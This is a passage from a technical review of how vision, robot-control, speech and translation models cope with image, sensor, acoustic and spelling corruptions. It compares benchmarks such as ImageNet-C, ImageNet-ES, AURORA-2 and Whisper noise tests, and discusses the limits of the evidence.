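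The table gives results for ResNet-50. The clothing score is mean average precision, averaged over the shifted test sets, and higher is better.

| Training | Error on renditions (%) | Error on French shopfronts (%) | Clothing score under shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
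| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on renditions by 10.7 points, to 53.2%. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, the error was 8.0%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary network, so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement.

The benefit didn't extend to the shopfronts, where DeepAugment and style transfer made the network worse. Every augmentation in the table raised the score on the shifted clothing images, but each raised it more on unshifted ones. That looks like a general improvement rather than a gain in robustness.

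On the blurry photographs, every tactic that had helped on ImageNet-C helped again, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a reasonable proxy for real corruptions. The result supports this for blur, but the photographs don't test natural noise, fog or compression. With 1,000 images, each measured error rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between tactics are hard to trust.

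### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams mostly agree about the measurements. Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment models and ImageNet-R to their comparison and found that ResNet-50 with both augmentations was 10.2 points above the curve on ImageNet-R. That model had no such advantage on ImageNetV2, and they report none for DeepAugment on ObjectNet. The dispute is therefore largely about which data sets should represent natural shifts in general.

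The data sets differ from the training data in different ways. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet, so there is no particular reason to expect its photographs to be blurred, noisy or oddly textured. Learning to tolerate damaged texture therefore gives a network little advantage there. ImageNet-R replaces natural textures with paint, thread or plastic, and style transfer and DeepAugment vary texture more than anything else. None of these augmentations imitates the differences in architecture and design between French and North American shopfronts.

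Robustness tactics may also have less to gain on ImageNetV2 than the raw scores suggest. Models lose 11 to 14 points on it, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis that estimates the loss at 3.6 points after correcting for bias in how its images were selected. If that estimate is right, most of the drop comes from selection bias, which no robustness tactic could fix.

Two teams using the same test set could also report different results, one weak transfer and the other strong, depending on which models they included. Across all the non-ordinary models, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R. Among models that used tactics other than adversarial training and no extra data, the correlation was 0.76.

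File format also affects how strongly robustness to a corruption correlates with robustness on other datasets. For changes in brightness, the correlation with robustness on ObjectNet was 0.11 when Taori and colleagues applied the corruption in memory and 0.48 when they used the published, lightly compressed files. Some of this difference could come from their separate implementation of the corruption.

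Most of these natural shifts, such as from photographs of dogs to cartoons or from Mexican pharmacies to French ones, aren't corruptions, so a tactic that fails on them may still help with rare sensor noise or bad weather. The blurry photographs are the most direct evidence on natural corruption in either study, and the gains did carry over to them.

### Shape bias and frequency preference

Some researchers have looked for a property of the trained network that would predict robustness regardless of the tactic used. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested several candidate properties on 48 ResNet-50 models that were trained with different methods and no outside data. They ran every test on one system with the same image processing because they had found that some published scores weren't comparable.

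They measured shape bias on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear covered in clocks. If a network chooses the shape's class 30 times and the texture's 70 times, its shape bias is 0.3. People score 0.96 on average, and the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. They measured frequency preference by keeping only the lowest or the highest frequencies of each image and dividing the resulting accuracy by clean accuracy. They also measured the critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition most.

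Under the texture hypothesis, networks with more shape bias should be more robust. Across the 48 models, the only regular pattern was that those with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with recognition of sketches and renditions, but not with accuracy on the robustness tests. The paper also cites an earlier augmentation that increased shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it came from changing the training and measuring the result.

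A preference for low frequencies did not predict robustness to corruptions across all the models. Adversarially trained networks followed a different trend from the others, so pooling the two groups hid relationships within each. A narrower critical band correlated strongly with robustness, but there were many exceptions, and adversarially trained networks accounted for some of the trend.

Surprisingly, networks that were better able to use high frequencies also performed better on everything except adversarial attacks. The benefit levelled off beyond a certain point, and even the strongest network recognised only 9% of images from high frequencies alone. This is compatible with the experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which networks that relied on coarse patterns performed better with noise but worse with fog and altered contrast.

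However, Gavrikov and Keuper compared these biases with raw accuracy, without subtracting the accuracy predicted from clean images. ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with most of the other benchmarks, so a link between high frequencies and robustness could mean that more accurate networks use more of the image. Their robustness score also averages two corruption benchmarks with ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but uncorrupted photographs.

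The paper computes 72 correlations, one for each combination of six measures of bias, four groups of benchmarks and three groupings of the models. At its 5% significance threshold, three or four would appear significant by chance alone. This is a reason to treat the weaker positive correlations as leads for further experiments, but it doesn't undermine the main negative finding that no single bias predicts performance across all the tests.

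### What the published studies tested

Drenkow and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work from January 2012 to July 2021 and included 53 studies. Of these, 38 concerned image classification, four object detection and two segmentation. Thirty-one studies proposed and tested a robustness tactic, 12 presented a more general method and tested its robustness, and nine only evaluated existing methods. These last three counts add up to 52, not 53.

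Researchers trained models on corruptions in 18 studies, and in 10 of those the training corruptions appeared to match the test corruptions. The review recommends using corruptions only in the final evaluation, not in training or tuning.

More studies also focused on sensor effects such as noise (25 studies) than on environmental effects such as rain or lighting (nine studies). The literature up to 2021 is therefore much more informative about sensor effects.

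Even with a robustness tactic in place, 11 studies reported a loss of more than 20% relative to clean accuracy under noise, and six of them reported a loss of more than 30%. The studies used different images and noise strengths, so these counts don't show how well a typical tactic works. A good tactic could lose more accuracy than a poor one if it was tested under stronger noise.

The review's selection rules also limit its conclusions. It left out preprints and most work on adversarial robustness, and its search ended before many of today's methods and web-trained models appeared.

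*BIRD* (2025) and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still train models on corruptions that match or resemble those in the test, but two examples don't show whether the practice has become more or less common since 2021.

### Are larger models more robust?

Wang and colleagues collected published scores and also ran their own tests in a single evaluation framework. They tested widely used vision models, from early convolutional networks to recent foundation models, on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄, the 3D corruptions and the image sequences of ImageNet-P.

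Their main finding is that robustness doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training set. They call the gains from large models negligible considering the additional computation, so a larger network may still do better.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers, and the mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 80.6 to 74.0 to 68.5. AugMix had already brought almost the same improvement to a ResNet-50 by changing only its training, and that network needs far less computation to run than the 500-layer one. Part of the gain from size may also reflect better general accuracy.

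The retest removes differences in evaluation, but a larger published model may also have a newer architecture, a different training recipe or more pretraining data, and any of these could hide or exaggerate the effect of size. All four test sets in the retest are synthetic, so the finding may not hold for naturally degraded photographs.

### Correlation across models and cause

A correlation across models doesn't show whether improving one kind of robustness would improve another. Taori and colleagues give the example of an earlier video study that reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on nearby frames and accuracy under changes in colour, without fully correcting for standard accuracy. With that correction, the correlations fell to between about 0.1 and 0.5.

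A network trained on changes in colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy under such changes, while an ordinary network lost 12. Across neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19, so robustness to saturation changes hardly helped with video.

In the published files, brightness had the highest correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of all the synthetic corruptions tested, at 0.56. But a ResNet-50 trained on altered brightness was 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 curve, about the same as a comparable network without that training. Something else that varies between the models, such as architecture or training data, could improve both scores and produce the correlation.

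The number of models can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 204 models include several versions of the same networks with blur filters of different lengths, and a series of EfficientNets with the same kind of adversarial training. If one training recipe happens to do well on two tests, ten variants of it add ten points to the graph but much less information than ten independent methods would.

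A weak correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect. Suppose one group of tactics makes networks robust to both sensor noise and noisy night photographs, while another helps with sensor noise but removes fine detail that networks need for the night photographs. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness could be near zero across both groups, even though the first group improves both. To find out whether a tactic helps with the night photographs, researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks with and without it and test them on those photographs.

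## Tests closer to real imaging conditions

Most corruption software changes one thing about a finished, well-exposed photograph, but a camera in poor light degrades a picture in several ways at once. If the light in a room falls to a quarter, the camera can keep the shutter open four times as long, which makes the smear from any steady movement four times as long. It can also open the aperture wider, which leaves less of the scene in focus, or raise its ISO setting, which amplifies the sensor's signal.

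Amplification restores the brightness but doesn't remove the extra noise that comes from collecting less light. If a pixel collects 400 photons, the count varies randomly by about $\sqrt{400}=20$, or 5% of the signal. If it collects only 100, the variation is about 10, or 10%, and the amplifier enlarges it along with the signal. Automatic cameras usually combine these responses, so the mix of blur, noise and altered contrast depends on the camera and the scene.

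### ImageNet-ES

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, produced such effects physically by displaying pictures from a 200-class version of ImageNet on a large screen in a dark room and photographing the screen. They photographed each picture with the ceiling lamps on and again with them off. The test set uses 1,000 pictures. Under each lighting condition, each picture has five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, one for every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures. The full collection, ImageNet-ES (for environment and sensor), also includes a larger set for tuning and contains 202,000 photographs in total.

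Between the darkest and brightest combinations of manual settings, the exposure time increases by a factor of 250, the light admitted by the aperture by about 10 and the amplification by 64, for a combined factor of roughly 160,000. Some photographs lost the features needed to recognise anything. An average over all 27 settings therefore reflects the experimenters' choice of settings rather than the way people use cameras.

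The first experiment fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with different kinds of augmentation. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Fine-tuning images | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment too | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops, resizing and flips, half studio photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
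| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised scores by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered them by 1.3 points on the real photographs. Training on studio photographs raised scores by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES, but those photographs were taken in the same room as the test images, with the same screen and camera and similar settings. The same training added less than a point on ImageNet-C.

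The value of these digital augmentations on ImageNet-ES is unsettled. The fine-tuning above used only 1,000 different pictures, and another comparison in the same paper suggests that augmentation does help with real cameras. A released ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix got 53.3% right under automatic exposure, against 32.2% for the ordinary network. However, Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the extra data may account for some of the 21-point difference.

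### Changing the camera instead of the model

The same study compared better models with better camera settings. "Best setting" means the manual setting with the highest accuracy on the test photographs.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
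| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

At its best setting, EfficientNet-B0 scored higher than OpenCLIP-h did under automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many weights. EfficientNet-B0 did not quite beat DINOv2-g. Choosing the best setting on the test photographs inflates the figures in the last column, but probably not by much, since the standard error with 2,000 photographs is about one point and ResNet-50 gained 48 points.

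I would worry more about the baseline.

Automatic exposure did worse than the average of the manual grid for eight of the eleven models tested, even though it is meant to find a good exposure. The dark room may be one reason, because a light meter that takes in the black surroundings would overexpose a bright screen. The screen also gives off much the same light whatever it displays, so a single setting can suit nearly every picture. A camera on a street would have neither the black surroundings nor the nearly constant light.

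Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this in a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. They made ImageNet-ES Diverse, a dataset of 192,000 photographs of objects that reflect light instead of emitting it, taken under six lighting arrangements. They also replaced the best camera setting, which nobody can know in advance, with one chosen by a rule called Lens. The camera photographs a scene with several settings, and the system keeps the photograph on which the classifier is most confident.

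Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, then tested a CLIP model on both collections. It recognised 87.6% of the original pictures. These are its accuracies on the photographs:

| Method | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 49.0 | 37.7 |
| Automatic exposure, best of seven test-time adaptation methods | 58.2 | 41.7 |
| Lens, no adaptation | 82.5 | 61.1 |
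| Vote over several selected photographs | 87.9 | 67.3 |

The last row is Im and colleagues' proposed method. It selects the photographs whose internal features are closest to those of ordinary ImageNet images, makes altered copies, and takes a vote among the most confident predictions. They also added software changes in hue, saturation and brightness to the seven adaptation methods, which lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons. Changing a file's brightness can't restore the detail lost in a saturated highlight.

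The comparison is uneven because the camera-control methods can choose among 27 photographs of each scene. Taking them all requires 2.41 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to move. With six photographs, the voting method still reached 86.7% and 63.8%, but the paper recommends it for static scenes such as industrial inspection. Accuracy on the reflecting objects also remained 20 points below accuracy on the original pictures, so the screen tests understated how hard the problem is to solve.

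### Can image quality predict errors?

Lens treats a classifier's confidence as a measure of image quality. Engineers also have standard measures of image quality, most of them calibrated to human ratings. If these measures predicted a classifier's errors, a developer could estimate how difficult a new collection of photographs would be for it without labelling them.

In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) tested four such measures on ImageNet-C. They evaluated each by the area under the curve, the probability that a correctly classified image has a better score than a misclassified one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the four measures ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 across three classifiers. The confidence of a different classifier reached 0.81 to 0.85.

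That alternative requires a classifier already trained for the task, so they also tried CLIP, which needs only the names of the classes. Its confidence ranked the 75 combinations of corruption and severity almost perfectly by average accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. It did poorly on single images, where the best variant reached 0.69 and some did worse than guessing. Averaging over 50,000 images cancels out differences in content, which probably explains the contrast. A developer could perhaps use such a score to notice that this month's photographs are harder than last month's, but not to decide which ones to distrust. Even the monthly comparison needs to be tested on real photographs, because all these corruptions were generated by software.

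### Estimating the effect of a cause

No camera has a dial for blur, but a developer can limit the exposure time. The audits in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* therefore measure sensitivity to causes. The auditor first draws a causal graph of the imaging process. In photography, arrows might run from lighting to exposure time, aperture and ISO, from all four to the image, and from the image to the prediction. The average causal effect of changing a factor $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde v$ is

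$$\mathrm{ACE}=\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=v)],$$

where $M$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $do$ marks an intervention on the factor.

Often nobody has to retake the photographs. Suppose half the scenes are bright and half dark, and the camera used a long exposure for 10% of the bright scenes and 90% of the dark ones. The classifier's accuracy is:

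| Scene | Short exposure | Long exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 90% | 85% |
| Dark | 60% | 55% |

Across all lighting conditions, accuracy is 87% for short exposures and 58% for long ones, but most of that 29-point gap is due to darkness. Because the graph has an arrow from lighting to exposure, the auditor compares photographs with the same lighting, and the effect of exposure is then 5 points. When there are many factors, the auditor trains a random forest (a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees) to predict correctness from the factor being studied and the variables that need adjusting for. The auditor then uses the forest to predict every image's outcome under both settings of the factor and averages the differences.

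The researchers checked the estimates on simulated cases where they knew the true effects. They drew ten random graphs, each linking the severities of five corruptions, and applied the corruptions to ImageNet photographs. The estimated effects were within one percentage point of the true ones on average. The true effects differed a great deal from those of isolated corruptions. Mild impulse noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points on otherwise clean images, but by only 7.0 and 12.4 points in two of the combined settings, presumably because other corruptions had already caused many of the errors.

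Mistakes in the graph had little effect on the average error. Removing up to four arrows at random raised it by at most 0.44 points, and adding up to four raised it by at most 0.04. Missing arrows do more harm because they can hide a variable that needs adjusting for. In the example above, an auditor who left out the arrow from lighting to exposure would report 29 points instead of 5.

Real photographs may be harder to audit. The test changed only the arrows and never left out a whole variable, such as dirt on the lens. An automatic camera also ties exposure closely to light, so there may be hardly any bright scenes with long exposures to compare, and the random forest would have to extrapolate. Public collections usually strip out the camera settings that the audit needs for each photograph, so all the paper's experiments used simulated conditions.

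### How severe are the corruptions?

An evaluator must also decide how often each severity occurs. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath tested models that divide simple scenes into objects, once with all severities equally likely and once with severities drawn from a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve. The half-normal distribution makes mild cases the most common but sets no maximum severity. For example, severities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 exceed 0.8 in 20% of draws and never exceed 1, while those from a half-normal distribution with scale 0.4 exceed 0.8 in about 5% of draws and exceed 1 in about 1%.

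Switching from uniform to half-normal severities raised SPAIR's overlap score under altered gamma from 25% to 31% but lowered it under motion blur from 47% to 31%. The choice of severity distribution can also affect whether one model looks better than another. GNM outscored SPAIR in the chain of dependent corruptions with uniform severities, but both scored 47% with half-normal ones.

### Driving and medicine

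Researchers have tested vision models for driving on both simulated and recorded weather. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues used the ImageNet-C software to corrupt images from several object-detection data sets, including Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Standard detectors kept only about 30 to 60% of their performance on clean images, and training on stylised images reduced the loss. Each corrupted image shows the same cars and pedestrians in the same places as the clean version, so the corruption must have caused the loss.

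ACDC, which Christos Sakaridis and colleagues released in 2021, contains about 4,000 real street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. Some show wet roads that reflect headlights or snow that hides the kerb, effects that a filter over a clear photograph doesn't reproduce. ACDC pairs each photograph with a clear-weather one of the same place, but the traffic differs, so a difference in accuracy reflects both the weather and the traffic. ACDC also mainly tests labelling every pixel, so comparing its scores with those of the simulated detection test can't show how realistic the simulation was.

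Hospitals are a natural test of augmentation because their scanners and settings differ. In 2020, Ling Zhang and colleagues trained networks to outline organs in scans from one source, applying a long sequence of random changes to the scans' quality, brightness and shape. On scans from other sources, these networks lost much less accuracy than networks trained with conventional augmentation. This is better evidence of transfer than a gain on simulated noise. But hospitals also differ in their patients and in how their experts draw outlines, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scanner. Medical image files normally record many acquisition settings, which would make it easier to check what caused a loss of accuracy than with ordinary photographs.

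### Walking robots

Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, trained controllers for a four-legged robot that uses a depth camera to cross ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps. In simulation, they corrupted the depth images in four ways. Flying pixels are false distances at random points, Gaussian noise shifts every distance slightly, dropout deletes patches, and a vine hangs close to the camera. The table gives the percentage of successful runs at the highest severity.

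| Controller and training | Clean | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Dropout | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no augmentation | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| Standard + flying pixels | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Standard + dropout | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| Standard + vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| REDACT, no augmentation | 96.0 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
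| REDACT + dropout | 95.8 | 75.3 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 62.4 |

The pattern is similar to that for image classifiers. Training on flying pixels helped with Gaussian noise, which also disturbs individual pixels, but it hardly helped with dropout. Training on vines made the standard controller worse on every other corruption.

REDACT divides the depth image's features into 24 cells and trains each cell to predict the same summary of the whole view. During use, it discards cells whose predictions are unusually far from the median of the others. It sets the threshold from clean images alone, so nobody has to specify a corruption. Discarding these cells raised success with the vine from 39.0% to 65.7%. It made no real difference under Gaussian noise, where robustness came mostly from a better image encoder.

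The physical trials were much smaller. With cardboard pillars beside the hurdles, REDACT succeeded in all five runs and two earlier controllers in none, though they had cleared plain hurdles in five and four runs. The difference is striking even for five runs, but the pillars are an unfamiliar sight, not a sensor fault. In a forest, REDACT crossed logs in seven of ten runs at each of two sites. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the robot sometimes slipped on the smooth wood, which is unrelated to its vision. Kirdwichai and colleagues did not run the other controllers on the logs, to avoid damaging the robot. They also report no physical trials of controllers trained with augmentation, so the unequal transfer in the table is a finding about simulation only.

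### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, measured how much the failure rate of these models would fall if one corruption were removed and the others stayed.

In simulation, the benefit of correcting one corruption sometimes depended on whether another was also corrected. When OpenVLA had both altered lighting and a changed camera view, the team's risk model estimated that correcting the lighting alone would cut the failure rate by 4 percentage points, correcting the view alone by 19, and correcting both by 86, close to the measured 85. Either corruption was enough to make most attempts fail, so a developer who tested each fix separately might wrongly conclude that neither corruption mattered much.

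The physical trials used a robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, with 25 attempts per condition. Near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points, fog by 56, blur by 24 and a distracting object by 4, or one attempt. The darkness and the object were physical, but the team added the fog and blur to the camera images with software. In the simulator, a related version of the same model, π0.5, had been sensitive mainly to blur. The simulator's ranking would have poorly predicted the arm's results, but this doesn't prove the simulator wrong, because the severities and the training also differed.

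Sobolewski and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to judge from images how responsible each corruption was. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the distracting object at 0.35, but the object's measured effect was 0.04. A corruption that is easy to see may do little harm to a particular robot.

### How often the conditions occur

None of these camera and robot experiments reports how often its conditions arise in use. ImageNet-ES gives every manual setting equal weight, ACDC has roughly equal numbers of photographs for its four conditions, and the robot arm made 25 attempts under each condition. This makes the conditions easy to compare but doesn't show which will cause the most failures in use. Suppose the arm works in near-darkness once in 1,000 tasks and with a blurred camera once in 20. At the measured rates, darkness would add about 10 failures in 10,000 tasks and blur about 120, even though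 darkness is four times as harmful when it occurs.

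## Experiments with noisy speech and text

Speech researchers built a test that separates familiar from unfamiliar corruptions long before image researchers did. In 2000, Hirsch and Pearce introduced AURORA-2, which scores a speech recogniser separately on noises that were in its training data and noises that weren't.

### AURORA-2

In the recordings, people read strings of one to seven English digits. A recogniser trains either on clean recordings or on a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The training noises are subway, car, exhibition hall and babble (many voices at once), and test set A uses the same four. Set B uses restaurant, street, airport and railway station noise. Set C uses subway and street noise, with a filter that imitates a phone line.

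The noise is additive, which means that software adds a noise recording to a speech recording at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $P$ is average power and the result is in decibels. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Suppose the speech has power 0.04 and the noise recording has power 0.01. A ratio of 10 dB requires noise with power 0.004. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the software multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63, before adding it. For 0 dB it multiplies the noise by 2.

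This kind of mixing leaves out some effects of real noise, such as people raising their voices. However, methods that did well on AURORA-2 also tended to do well on AURORA-3, a later task with speech recorded in cars.

Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001) tested a correction method called SPLICE in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*. The table gives word error rates in percent, averaged over signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB. The rows without SPLICE were calculated from the accuracies and relative improvements in the paper.

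| Recogniser's training data | Correction | Set A (training noises) | Set B (other noises) | Set C (phone filter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | None | 38.7 | 44.2 | 33.9 |
| Clean speech | SPLICE | 13.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| Clean and noisy speech | None | 12.2 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Clean and noisy speech | SPLICE | 9.4 | 18.0 | 13.4 |

Without SPLICE, training on four noises cut errors by 68% on those noises (set A) and by 69% on four others (set B). This transfer looks much better than what Geirhos and colleagues found between two kinds of image noise, but the set B noises aren't held-out corruptions in the strict sense. Droppo and Acero point out in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions* that these noises have long-term spectra similar to those of the training noises, with energy spread over low and high frequencies in much the same way. Errors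 fell by only 52% on set C, which adds a different kind of change, a phone filter. Set C was the easiest set for the recogniser trained on clean speech and the hardest for the one trained on noisy speech.

SPLICE estimates clean speech features from noisy ones. It learns its corrections from clean and noisy versions of the same recordings, using only the noises in set A. For the recogniser trained on noisy speech, it cut errors on set A by 23% but raised them on set B by 31%. The overall error rate changed by less than 0.1 points, so the average shows neither effect. For the recogniser trained on clean speech, a weaker baseline, SPLICE reduced errors on all three sets, so a comparison with that baseline alone would not have revealed the increase on set B.

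Droppo and Acero later trained the corrections to improve recognition directly. On set A, the largest version lowered the error rate from 7.16% to 6.37%. On set B, the lowest error rate was 7.21%, down from 7.38%, after one round of training. Further rounds raised the set B error again, and for most versions it rose above the starting point. These recognisers were hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, so the results are evidence about training on noise in general rather than about neural networks.

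People cope with both added noise and phone filtering. In *What's the difference?* (2013), Meyer played part of AURORA-2 to ten listeners. At 0 dB they recognised about 96% of the digits, compared with 45% for the reference recogniser trained on noisy speech. The phone filter made no noticeable difference to the listeners, but of the five noise conditions at 0 dB, the recogniser scored lowest on the one with the filter.

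### Masking parts of the sound

*SpecAugment* (2019), a widely used augmentation for neural speech recognisers, blanks parts of a spectrogram, which plots a sound's frequencies over time, rather than adding noise. A frequency mask has a random width $f$ between 0 and a maximum $F$ and a random starting channel $f_0$, and it blanks channels $f_0$ to $f_0+f-1$ for the whole recording. With 80 channels, $f=20$ and $f_0=30$, it blanks channels 30 to 49. A time mask blanks a block of consecutive time steps in the same way, up to a set share of the recording. SpecAugment also slightly stretches or compresses the timing. A fixed number of time masks can be too few for a long recording, so *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) adapts the masking to the recording's length.

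SpecAugment resembles a robustness tactic because it was designed to make recognisers tolerate small distortions in timing and the loss of parts of the signal. However, the original paper presented it as a way to improve ordinary recognition accuracy, and its tests used standard speech collections without added noise. There is also no strong reason to expect it to help in a noisy room, because masking removes energy from the spectrogram while noise adds it.

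*ASR Under Noise* (2025) compared the two directly by fine-tuning versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on Javanese and Sundanese. These are the smallest version's word error rates on Javanese, in percent. They can exceed 100% because words the recogniser adds also count as errors.

| Fine-tuning | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 101.5 | 84.0 | 72.2 | 60.4 |
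| Clean speech with SpecAugment | 106.4 | 83.0 | 72.6 | 61.0 |
| Noisy speech | 90.9 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 65.1 |

SpecAugment made almost no difference at 5 dB or above, and it made the model worse at 0 dB. Training on noise helped at 5 dB and below but made results on clean speech almost five points worse. This model is so inaccurate that the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a good recogniser.

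### Whisper in a noisy pub

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced Whisper and compared it with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The test added white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, or a recording of a busy pub. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the noise is barely audible, many of the LibriSpeech models made fewer errors than Whisper, which was not trained on LibriSpeech. As the noise grew louder, the LibriSpeech models lost accuracy faster than Whisper, and all of them did worse than Whisper in pub noise below 10 dB.

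As with CLIP and ImageNet-C, exposure to similar noise during training could explain much of this. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web. If only 1% of it had loud background chatter, that would be 6,800 hours, about seven times the length of LibriSpeech. The models also differed in size and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

*Distil-Whisper* (2023) suggests that Whisper's robustness to noise comes from its encoder, the part that turns sound into features. The paper copied the encoder, kept it fixed, and trained a new, smaller part to produce the text. The resulting model tolerated noise about as well as the original.

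*Whisper-AT* (2023) found that Whisper's encoder features contain so much information about background sounds that they can also be used to identify those sounds. The paper suggests that Whisper recognises speech *conditional* on the noise instead of filtering the noise out. If that's right, training a network to give the same features for clean and noisy recordings is only one way to achieve robustness.

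### Speech systems in 2026

Moderate steady noise no longer seems to be a difficult test for speech recognition models. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that Gaussian noise at 10 dB had little effect on the overall error rates of recent models. Strong reverberation, the echo of a room, still raised the error rates of some. Reverberation delays and repeats the speech itself, so, much like AURORA-2's phone filter, it alters the speech signal instead of adding a separate sound to it.

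*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used speech recognition systems on WildASR, a benchmark of real human speech in four languages. The benchmark varies the acoustic environment, the speakers and the kind of language separately. Accuracy fell severely under some conditions and much less under others, and robustness in one language or condition did not reliably carry over to another. Only the environmental part concerns corruptions as defined here, since a child's voice or an unfamiliar dialect is not a degraded version of another recording. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) divides background sound further, with separate tests for music, noise such as traffic, and conversations in which people talk over each other.

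Tay and colleagues also found that when the audio was incomplete or degraded, systems often produced plausible sentences that nobody had spoken. For a voice assistant, this is worse than an obvious failure because the language model that acts on the transcript receives fluent text with no sign that the recording was bad.

### Misspelled words in translation

Text can be corrupted too, and here the standard experiment is about translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, used transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, which the models had to translate into English. They made four kinds of artificial error:

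- swapping two neighbouring letters inside each word (*noise* becomes *nosie*);
- shuffling all the letters except the first and last;
- shuffling all the letters;
- replacing one letter with a neighbouring key on the keyboard.

For natural errors, they collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then replaced every word that had a misspelling in their list. This changed 40 to 51% of the words in the test sets, a far higher error rate than in most real writing.

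All the models tested did badly. The table shows results for one model, which translates from French and uses a convolutional network to build each word's representation from its letters. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Clean | Swapped letters | Fully shuffled | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
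| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Fully shuffled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Shuffled + keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Shuffled + keyboard + natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

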